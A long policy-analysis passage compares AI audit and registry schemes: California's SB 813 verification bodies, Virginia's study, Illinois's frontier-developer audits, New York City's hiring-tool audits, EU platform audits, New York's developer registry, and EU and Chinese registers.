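Fathom brought the idea to California by sponsoring SB 813, a bill by Democratic Senator Jerry McNerney. The bill first called the private bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" and later "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). Successive versions removed the main benefit for developers.

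| Version | Who would approve the private bodies | Legal effect for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Attorney General | Immunity from civil claims over harm caused by certified AI |
| May 2025 | The Attorney General | Courts presume that the developer took reasonable care, unless the injured person proves otherwise |
| January 2026 | A new AI standards and safety commission | No special protection |
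| Signed in September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant evidence in court but does not decide the case |

California's SB 813 originally offered immunity (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025) but later offered only a presumption (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The presumption was a much smaller benefit, since injured people generally have to prove carelessness anyway.

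According to the official digests of SB 813, the early versions would have required each private body to submit a plan for dealing with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and models that escape human control. The body could have withdrawn a certificate from a model that no longer met its requirements. The Attorney General's approval would have needed renewal after three years.

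In 2026, Sen. Jerry McNerney changed his bill and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan changed hers, AB 1405, so that the two would work together. A commission of industry experts, academics and officials would write voluntary standards, according to *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, from McNerney's office. By mid-year, the plan included two sets of standards, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. One would test whether an AI system complied with state law, and a more demanding set would identify systems that went well beyond it. The legislature then removed the commission before passing the bill on August 30.

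The signed text of SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). An applicant must describe its staff's qualifications and the tests and measurements it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess risk competently and stay independent. A developer can pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

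The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These must cover conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things. Working groups will advise on standards and must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

Little of the original regulatory market remains. The state does not set a safety target, developers do not have to hire an IVO, and those that do receive no safe harbor. Designation indicates that an IVO is competent but gives it no power to regulate. The federal FRONTIER Act would come closer to Clark and Hadfield's plan by requiring the largest developers to retain a licensed IVO.

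Without the safe harbor, a bad certificate no longer stops victims from suing. But the state also has less influence over developers, because they lose no legal protection if their IVO loses its designation. A developer might still hire an IVO to reassure customers or insurers, or to have evidence that it took care if somebody sues. A lenient IVO could serve these purposes too, as long as customers and courts could not tell it from a strict one.

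The law requires each IVO to send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on changes to its funding or governance. The report does not have to include assessment results, so the agency could not use it to see that one IVO approved every client while another rejected half. The agency could ask for such figures when it writes the application requirements, although the law does not require it to.

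### The arguments for and against the law

Fathom (2026) describes independent verification organizations (IVOs) as expert-led bodies that verify whether AI systems meet safety standards. Ball argues more fully for letting several IVOs develop their own methods, because nobody yet knows the best way to govern frontier AI and competing bodies could discover methods that a single agency would miss. Sen. Jerry McNerney made a more political case. His office quoted him as saying that California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so".

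The Business Software Alliance (BSA) objected to AB 1405 over a lack of standards and resources, and these objections also matter for IVOs. If each IVO uses its own measurements, a buyer may be unable to compare two certificates, and the same few experts will have to staff all the competing bodies.

Ball would respond to the lack of standards by experimenting, while BSA saw it as a reason not to make audits compulsory. SB 813 fits both positions because it lets IVOs try out methods without requiring anyone to use an IVO. Satisfying both would be harder if the state later made verification compulsory, as California's November recommendations propose. The experiment will also be of little use unless somebody compares the IVOs' results, for example by giving several of them the same model with known faults.

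### Virginia's study

Virginia considered a stronger scheme and then ordered a study instead. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), which Delegate Cliff Hayes introduced in January, would have required every IVO to get a licence from the state's information technology agency. Each applicant would define an acceptable level of risk, choose how to measure it and set targets. The agency could license an IVO for some risks and not others, so an IVO might be allowed to verify a chatbot's security but not its effect on children.

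The bill would have required IVOs to report their combined results every year, along with a list of the systems they had verified. The state would have published these reports with sensitive details removed, making a lenient IVO easier to spot than it will be in California. But the bill did not cover models before their release, so it would have missed dangers that arise inside a developer.

The bill was also unusually strict about revoking licences. The agency would have had to revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete, or if a verified system caused material harm of a kind the IVO was meant to prevent. The agency could have let the IVO try to correct the problem first if the public interest required it.

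This would discourage careless approvals, but it could also punish careful IVOs. If an IVO verified 50 systems and each had an independent 2 percent chance of causing such harm in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 64 percent. A careful IVO with many clients could therefore be more likely to lose its licence than a careless one with few. A fairer rule would depend on whether the IVO had missed something a competent assessor would have found.

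The legislature replaced the scheme with an instruction to its Joint Commission on Technology and Science. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) requires the commission to consider whether anyone can measure the relevant risks, what other states do and how much a system of IVOs would cost. If the commission favours such a system, it must also examine whether licensing is feasible and which agency could run it.

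The votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0, which Fathom presented as a sign of growing consensus, show broad support for studying IVOs. Studying them is much less controversial than licensing them.

The commission's report was due by November 1, 2026, and the Virginia General Assembly's list of required reports showed it as pending before that date. Kutner (2026) reported in *Delegate* that Hayes said in October that Virginia would regulate AI in 2027. His comments followed recommendations from a different body, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, so they do not show whether he will propose licensing IVOs again.

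## What happens when the law requires an audit?

Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, whereas California's SB 813 lets a developer do without an outside verifier. Illinois was the first US state to impose this requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a note from the law firm Skadden. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. Campaigners had also wanted audits in the California and New York laws on frontier AI, but neither law kept the requirement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

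### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to be audited, and defines them by the same thresholds of computing power and revenue as New York. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. It sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

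The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act. Under that section, a large frontier developer must:

- write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year;
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, including summaries of its risk assessments;
- send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months;
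- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework;
- explain any redactions in the documents it publishes.

The audit does not cover the duty to report critical safety incidents or the protections for whistleblowers, which are in other parts of the Illinois Act. Summaries by law firms, including Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), describe the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act, but the text is narrower. An auditor might still come across an unreported incident, because the framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents. Oddly, the Act sets a stricter standard for federal law, which developers may follow instead of the Illinois rules only if it requires audits of incident reporting as well as risk assessment.

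The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it publishes under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not expressly entitle the auditor to question staff or test a model. An auditor who wanted to do either would have to argue that the access clause implied that right or negotiate it in the contract.

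The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied. It must also describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, recommend improvements, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Readers will learn who did the audit, any conflicts of interest they had, their method and the kind of information they saw.

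Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

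State officials may ask for access to the report, but the Act grants it "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public-records requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation. Unlike the federal FRONTIER Act, however, the Act gives them no routine way to do so.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a violation. A company that skips the audit, withholds a required document or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at AAL-2, the second of their four assurance levels, costs $1 million or more. A developer that skipped its first audit might therefore pay no more in penalties than it saved in fees, although the bad publicity could cost it more.

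### Keeping a promise and making a good one

An auditor can check compliance, meaning whether a developer follows its own safety framework, or adequacy, meaning whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test every new model on 200 questions about biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model answers more than 160 correctly. A new model answers 120 correctly, and the developer releases it. An auditor checking compliance would find that the developer had followed its framework. An auditor checking adequacy would ask whether these questions measure the danger, and whether a model that answers 120 correctly could already help somebody make a weapon.

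Records and interviews can usually settle whether the company complied. Adequacy takes scientific judgement, and competent experts may disagree about it.

Illinois requires an audit of whether a developer complies with its own framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, such as setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, securing model weights and managing the risks of internal use. The Act doesn't set the thresholds or define an acceptable level of risk. A company with a weak framework could follow it exactly and receive a clean report.

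The penalties may even encourage weak frameworks, because a promise of "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break, unlike a commitment to a specific test. A developer can also loosen its framework during the year, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The next auditor would then measure the developer against the looser version, although outsiders could at least criticise the published change.

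Two provisions bring the audit closer to adequacy. The auditor has to assess internal controls, which involves some judgement about whether they work. The auditor also checks compliance with the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it is hard to decide whether a claim such as "this model poses little risk" is misleading without examining the risk. But the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a cautious auditor could check only whether the company had some basis for its claim.

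Checking compliance is still useful because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a company skipped its promised tests to meet a launch date. The FRONTIER Act would assign the two questions to different bodies for the largest developers.

### Who may do the Illinois audits

The Illinois audits begin a year before California's register of auditors is due to open under AB 1405, and that register probably would not cover them anyway. Illinois has no register, licence or inspection scheme for auditors, so the only safeguards are those in the Act's audit clause.

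The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. A large accountancy firm that brings in consultants could therefore qualify. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The audit must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, although nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for frontier AI.

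The developer chooses its auditor and is the first to judge whether that auditor is competent. If it chose badly, the Attorney General could argue that the developer had not obtained the audit the law requires, and seek a penalty from it. The Act provides no penalty for the auditor. It also doesn't stop an auditor from taking a job with the developer the week after signing the report. It is unclear whether a lucrative consulting contract, which was one of the conflicts at Enron, would count as a "financial interest".

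Latham & Watkins expect few candidates to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may have no formal auditing experience. They suggest that cybersecurity auditing firms could acquire the expertise by 2028. Having only three or four possible auditors would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient one, but also for the state to reject a poor one.

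### New York City's hiring law

New York City has required audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The main measure is the impact ratio. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 42 women. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate, 42 percent, divided by the men's, 50 percent, which is 0.84. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and warrants further investigation. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

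For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023. Each student acted as a determined job seeker and spent up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
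| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These numbers may not reflect mass disobedience. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" a decision, which the city defines as being the only factor, outweighing every other factor, or overruling other conclusions, including a human's. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that companies essentially decide for themselves whether they meet this test. Two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

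A missing audit might therefore mean that the employer had no such tool, had decided that the law did not cover its tool, or was breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance", and because of it they could not calculate how many employers had broken the law.

The audits that employers did publish were suspiciously favourable. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results.

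*Null Compliance* suggests that employers may have a financial reason not to publish an audit. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. A lawyer might reasonably advise an employer to risk the fine.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, and only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had an audit among them. The city kept no central collection, and some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, erasing the earlier results.

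Many of the audits also lacked data on applicants' sex or race. Suppose the tool in the example above had also rejected 20 women who left the question about sex blank. Counting them would lower the women's selection rate to 35 percent and the impact ratio to 0.70. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for such missing data, they found that the impact ratios of tools with acceptable published results could often fall below 0.8.

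Part of the trouble is that the law regulates employers, while outside vendors build and run most of the tools. Neither an employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's training data or internal systems. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that the city's rules also leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

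### The comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law over its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called the enforcement "ineffective".

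The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the audits' quality, the auditors' independence, the data and methods used, and where employers had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm sells such audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement. The department had not consulted technical specialists in another city office who could have helped.

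The department mostly waited for complaints, and few arrived. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, 75 percent of them never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Applicants rejected by software may also never learn that the software exists, which makes it hard for them to complain.

The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to research why complaints were so rare, to look for unreported violations, or to fully investigate those the comptroller had identified. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to be more aggressive in its enforcement in general under Sam Levine, who became commissioner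 in 2026, and reports that the department's funding and staff have grown.

### Platform audits in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services that 10 percent of the EU's population visit each month (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These companies must assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children, and hire an independent auditor at least once a year.

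The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". For either of the last two, the article reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) requires the auditor to recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then publishes a report on how it is carrying out the recommendations. Illinois also requires auditors to make recommendations where they find deviations, but it doesn't require the developer to respond to them.

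Auditors published reports on 19 services in the first round, in late 2024. KPMG, an accountancy firm that does some of these audits, counted 18 negative reports. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* identifies Wikipedia as the exception. Employers in New York also had to publish bad results, but they could decide that the law did not cover them. The platforms could not make that decision themselves, because the European Commission designates the services subject to the strictest rules.

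A platform can receive a negative report even if it met some of its legal duties. In an analysis that seems to count each duty separately, KPMG (2026) found that 72 percent of opinions were positive in the first round and 79 percent in the second, while negative opinions fell from 11 to 6 percent. The platforms may have improved or may have learned what auditors wanted to see.

In the first round, some auditors issued disclaimers of opinion, meaning that they declined to reach a conclusion (KPMG, 2025). KPMG's later analysis found that European Commission investigations still constrained auditors' overall conclusions in the second round. Auditors have good reason not to judge a question that the regulator is about to decide, but readers then learn least from the audits about the practices that most concern the regulator.

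It is harder to tell whether auditors disagreed with one another. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) highlights compliance benchmarks that the platforms defined themselves. When each company supplies its own benchmark and hires its own auditor, a harsher verdict may reflect a worse platform, a stricter auditor or a more demanding benchmark. Comparing auditors properly would require two of them to examine the same platform against the same criteria.

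*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (DSA Observatory, 2025) reports that the social network X disagreed with its first auditor and hired a different firm, BDO, for the next round instead of working towards the first auditor's recommendations. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but the investigation behind the fine began before any auditor had reported.

A Commission official was more positive about the first round, saying that auditors had "diligently" examined the companies' inner workings and that many companies were already correcting themselves (Bertuzzi, 2024, *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*). Solarova and Pecher (2026), who studied audits of the rules on recommendation algorithms and targeted advertising, write that little is known about how well the audits ensure compliance.

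Publishing the reports has at least made them easier for outsiders to study. As the third round came out, Scott and Jahangir (2026) announced in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* a public library that lets an AI assistant search the risk assessments, audits and follow-up reports together. The audits will also apply more directly to AI developers, because in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, as a search engine, to the services under the strictest rules.

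### Which failures could recur in Illinois?

| What went wrong | Where | Does the Illinois wording prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies decided for themselves that the law did not cover them | New York City | Mostly. Coverage depends on computing power and revenue |
| The company with the duty lacked the technical data | New York City | Yes. The duty falls on the model's developer |
| Companies kept bad audits private | New York City | Partly. They must publish within 30 days but may redact |
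| Nobody collected the audits | New York City | Partly. Two state offices receive copies, but neither has to publish them |
| The regulator overlooked faults in the audits | New York City | No. Nobody has a duty to review them |
| Companies set their own benchmarks | European Union | No. Each developer writes its own framework |
| A company replaced its auditor after criticism | European Union | No. It can choose a new one every year |
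| Auditors declined to conclude | European Union | Unclear. The report must address compliance, but the Act doesn't cover an auditor who cannot tell |

Illinois deals best with the problem that most weakened New York City's law, which was companies' discretion over whether the law applied to them. Coverage in Illinois depends partly on revenue, which is easy to establish, and a developer cannot escape the law by saying that humans make the final decision. The state will also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, so anyone can see that something is wrong if a listed company's website has no audit when one is due. Companies still have some discretion, because they count their own computing operations and the Act does not require anyone to check the figure.

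Developers still have a motive to hide bad results. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. Hiding a report will be harder for a developer than it was for a New York employer, because the state will know that one is due. But the developer could redact the report heavily. It could also press the auditor to soften the draft, since the 30 days start only when the company receives the report.

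Enforcement is the Act's weakest point. The agency and the Attorney General "shall review" developers' incident reports, but the Act does not require them to review audit reports. If officials merely file the audits, Illinois could repeat the experience of New York City, where people outside the responsible department were the first to read the audits carefully. The agency can charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering the Act, so it may be able to pay for technical reviewers without asking the legislature for more money.

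## What would a registry of AI developers record?

Illinois will publish a list of developers that shows which companies will owe an audit, but not what the auditors found. New York's registry is similar. The state's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) opened a registration portal on November 10, 2026, and large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

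DIGIT belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which regulates New York's banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee in September, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). He is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT will also receive developers' incident reports, write an annual report on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law.

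### New York's form, field by field

Section 1428 of the General Business Law, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), specifies what the registry contains. A large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part.

| Field | What the developer files | Does the state have to publish it? |
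|---|---|---|
| Identity | Its name and all other names it does business under | Yes, at least the developer's name |
| Offices | Its main place of business and every office in New York | No |
| Owners of a private company | Everyone who holds 5 percent or more, and everyone who did in the past five years | No |
| Owners of a listed company | Anyone who holds 50 percent or more | No |
| Contacts | Three people to contact | No, and it may not |

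The ownership rule is much stricter for private companies. A private developer must name an investor who holds 6 percent of it, while a listed developer can leave out anyone who holds less than 50 percent. Federal securities law partly makes up for this, because it already requires most people who own over 5 percent of a listed company to disclose their stakes.

A statement lasts two years. The developer must file a new one sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes or if anything in the statement changes materially.

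Registered developers also pay for the system in pro rata shares, but the section does not specify whether those shares are equal or depend on a company's size.

A developer that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, imposed after a hearing. A year without filing would cost $365,000, or about 0.07 percent of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The developer would also owe its unpaid share of the costs, so it could not save money by staying off the list. The attorney general can sue separately over some other violations, such as a failure to submit required reports. On November 17 she announced a unit for this work, and it was still hiring.

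The law bars DIGIT from including the contact details in its published list. This suggests that DIGIT may publish the other fields, but it does not have to.

### What the form leaves out

Section 1428 does not require a developer to disclose which models it has built, how much computing power it used or what its tests showed. It also does not require the developer to disclose audit reports, past failures, lawsuits or penalties. The US accounting board, by contrast, requires an audit firm to disclose legal and disciplinary proceedings when it registers.

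Some of the missing information is available elsewhere. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website with each new or substantially modified frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe outsiders' role in them. They also send the department a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of their frontier models, normally every three months, according to Davis Polk, a law firm. Section 1428 doesn't require DIGIT to link any of these documents to the developer's entry.

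DIGIT could fix much of this itself. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office" beyond the listed fields, and the office can make rules, as the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It might ask each developer for a list of its models with links to the reports on them, or for the conclusion of an audit that another state required. It is less certain that a court would let it demand a history of failures, because the statute's fields all concern who the developer is and who owns it.

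According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), a proposed second version of New York's law would also require independent, state-licensed audits, give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, and potentially limit the computing resources companies use. The registry would be an obvious place to record whether each developer had passed its audit.

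### Registering models

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed that national governments register each frontier model before its developer releases it. An entry would cover:

- the developer, and whether the model is open source;
- the model's size in parameters, with a high-level description of its architecture;
- the computing power that went into training and later improvements, and the type of hardware;
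- the amount, type and origin of the training data;
- the security measures that protect the model's key components;
- the developer's tests and their results;
- what the model does, and how the developer monitors it after release.

Developers already have most of this information, so McKernon and colleagues expect registration to add little work. A developer would not have to meet any safety standard to register. Twice a year, it would confirm that its entries were still accurate or update them.

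Developers could also group related models into a family and keep full entries only for the most capable model on each measure. If a family had ten versions, with one the best at programming and another the best at biology, the developer might keep two full entries. This reduces paperwork, but a less capable version with looser safeguards can be more dangerous.

Officials could use the figures on computing power to forecast what later models might be able to do. McKernon and colleagues point out that governments keep registries for many other risky products. Chemical companies in the EU must register and provide safety data on any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must tell the government who has access to them and how the laboratory secures them. Officials inspect the laboratories to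 confirm this, and they check the backgrounds of key staff. Unlike the pathogen programme, the proposed AI registry would rely mostly on what developers report about themselves.

McKernon and colleagues propose fining developers a percentage of their annual turnover for failing to comply. Their summary of the plan doesn't specify the percentage, but at 1 percent, a developer with an annual turnover of $500 million would owe $5 million. New York's daily penalty would take nearly fourteen years to reach that sum.

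### Visibility to courts and regulators

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) contains the fullest argument for such a registry. Hadfield also co-wrote *AI Model Registries*, and both papers build on a proposal she published with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in July 2023, so they are not independent support for the idea.

She argues that governments cannot regulate what they cannot see. States have long mapped land and recorded people's names to collect taxes, and they now register companies, doctors, cars and pesticides. Registration also helps courts. A company has to name someone to accept legal papers on its behalf, so an injured person knows whom to sue.

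Until late 2022, governments could usually learn enough about AI because it was part of an identifiable company's product or process, such as a bank's credit scoring. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its developer keeps secret most of what it knows about the model. Engineers outside a car company can study a car by buying it and taking it apart, but academic researchers cannot reproduce the training of a frontier model.

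Hadfield wrote in February 2026 that the United States had no registration regime specifically for AI. New York's registry now meets part of her aim. It gives the state three contacts at each developer to handle inquiries from government bodies, but their details stay off the public list. Officials learn nothing new about the models from the registry unless they combine its entries with the reports that developers file elsewhere.

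Hadfield would keep the filings confidential, as governments do with tax returns. The registry's staff would use the filings to build expertise, and might later form the core of a regulator.

Under her plan, business customers would also face penalties for buying a model or its services without checking its registration, much as employers do for hiring someone without checking their right to work. Foreign developers would therefore have to register to reach the market.

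This check would also create an off-switch. If a developer reported that its model had a dangerous ability that its competitors had not yet tested for, the government could suspend the model's registration, and business customers would have to stop using it. For this to work quickly, a customer's software might have to check the model's status every time it sent a request.

A registration that the government can suspend is close to a licence, even if the government registers every applicant. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues note in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that regulators often blur registration and licensing. A power to suspend registrations would therefore need protections like those the federal FRONTIER Act attaches to its emergency orders, with a stated ground for suspension and a quick hearing. Section 1428 gives DIGIT no power to suspend a registration.

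The off-switch works through customers, so it also would not affect a model that the developer runs only for its own staff. Hadfield leaves open whether a business would have to check the registration of a model that it downloads and uses internally.

### A public register for buyers

*Towards an AI Accountability Policy* (Grabowicz, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public register of commercial AI systems that pose a risk to society. A system here means a finished product, such as a hiring tool, and a single frontier model may be part of thousands of these products. The register would group systems by intended use and list the same kinds of measurements for every system in a group. A hospital could then compare products, which a confidential registry would not help it do.

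The right measurement depends on how the AI is used. Buyers of self-driving cars might want to know how far a car travels between crashes. Companies' existing figures can mislead because people drive in all conditions, while the AI may have driven mostly in good ones. The registry would therefore report crash rates under conditions typical of human driving. For hiring tools, it might report how selection rates differ between groups of applicants. A similar difference in which patients are selected for special care could be fair in a hospital, because patients from one ethnic group may be sicker and need that care more often.

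These comparisons could help job applicants in court. If a hiring method puts one group at a disadvantage, a US employer can defend it as a business necessity. The applicant can answer that another method would meet the employer's needs with less harm, but applicants rarely have information about the alternatives. A public table of hiring tools would give them some of that information.

The weak point is that developers would test their own systems, using automated tools to run tests defined by a public office. Grabowicz and colleagues want to keep costs low for academics, open-source projects and small companies, which is also why they oppose compulsory licences. But the results published under New York City's hiring law were suspiciously favourable even though outside auditors had produced them. Grabowicz and colleagues recognise that developers tailor their systems to familiar tests, so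 they want tests to include situations the developer has not seen.

This design suits products with one clear purpose. A general-purpose chatbot would belong in dozens of groups, and a frontier model's most serious risks might not fit any of them.

### The European and Chinese registers

The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, which the European Commission maintains. It covers systems for certain purposes in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Before selling such a system, its provider must enter:

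- the provider's name and contact details;
- the system's trade name, intended purpose and instructions for use;
- a short description of its data and how it works;
- the EU countries where it is available;
- any certificate from an outside body;
- whether it is still on the market or the provider has recalled it.

Public authorities that use these systems must also register their use. The database has no field for accidents or an auditor's criticisms, so a reader might see that a provider had recalled its product but not why.

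The public can see most entries, but entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and some national authorities can read. People may lose their liberty because of errors by those systems and will be unable to look the system up. Systems that protect critical infrastructure are listed in national registers instead.

A company can argue that a product intended for one of the listed purposes does not pose a significant risk, but it must still register the product and summarize its reasons. New York City had no such rule for hiring tools, so outsiders could not tell exempt employers from those breaking the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this registration requirement and postponing the rules for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

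General-purpose models have separate rules. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. The Commission must publish a list of models it classes as posing systemic risk, and it can add a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, runs two filing systems. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people have had to file within ten working days of starting the service. They submit the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment. The public can look up the company, the product and a short account of how the algorithm works and what it is for, but cannot read the self-assessment.

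Rules for generative AI followed in August 2023. A company that offers the public a chatbot with similar influence must pass a security assessment, and in practice it waits for the regulator's acceptance before launching. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the ones it is tested on. The first category of risk in the standard is content that violates "core socialist values". The public list includes little more than the names of the model and the company, the region and the date.

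China's filing system for generative AI is in effect a licensing system, and much of it concerns political speech. The regulator had accepted 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, which shows that a government can process filings in large numbers. But outsiders cannot tell from the published entries whether the assessments were accurate.

### The threshold of 10^26 operations

New York's registry depends on a single training-compute threshold, 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. He also wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically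 been too high, so a regulator could not rely on them to decide which models the law covers.

The effect depends on whether a duty attaches to the developer or to the model. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *The RAISE Act* (2026) that a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, so training one sufficiently large model is enough to qualify. Kaplan's statement covers most but not all of the year's Claude models, so Anthropic presumably remains a frontier developer.

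Two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, each have over $500 million in revenue. Alder trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 and still sells it. In 2027, both companies release models that are equally good and better than Alder's earlier one. Each new model took only 6 × 10^25 operations to train, which is the most Birch has ever used for one model.

| Duty under New York's law | Alder | Birch |
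|---|---|---|
| Register with DIGIT | Yes | No |
| Publish a transparency report on the 2027 model | No | No |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Only for the 2025 model | No |

Alder is on the list, but the state learns only about its older, weaker model. Alder could apparently leave the registry by retiring that 2025 model, because section 1428 applies only to developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. Birch never appears in the registry. An accident with either company's 2027 model would also fall outside the legal definition of a critical safety incident, which requires a frontier model.

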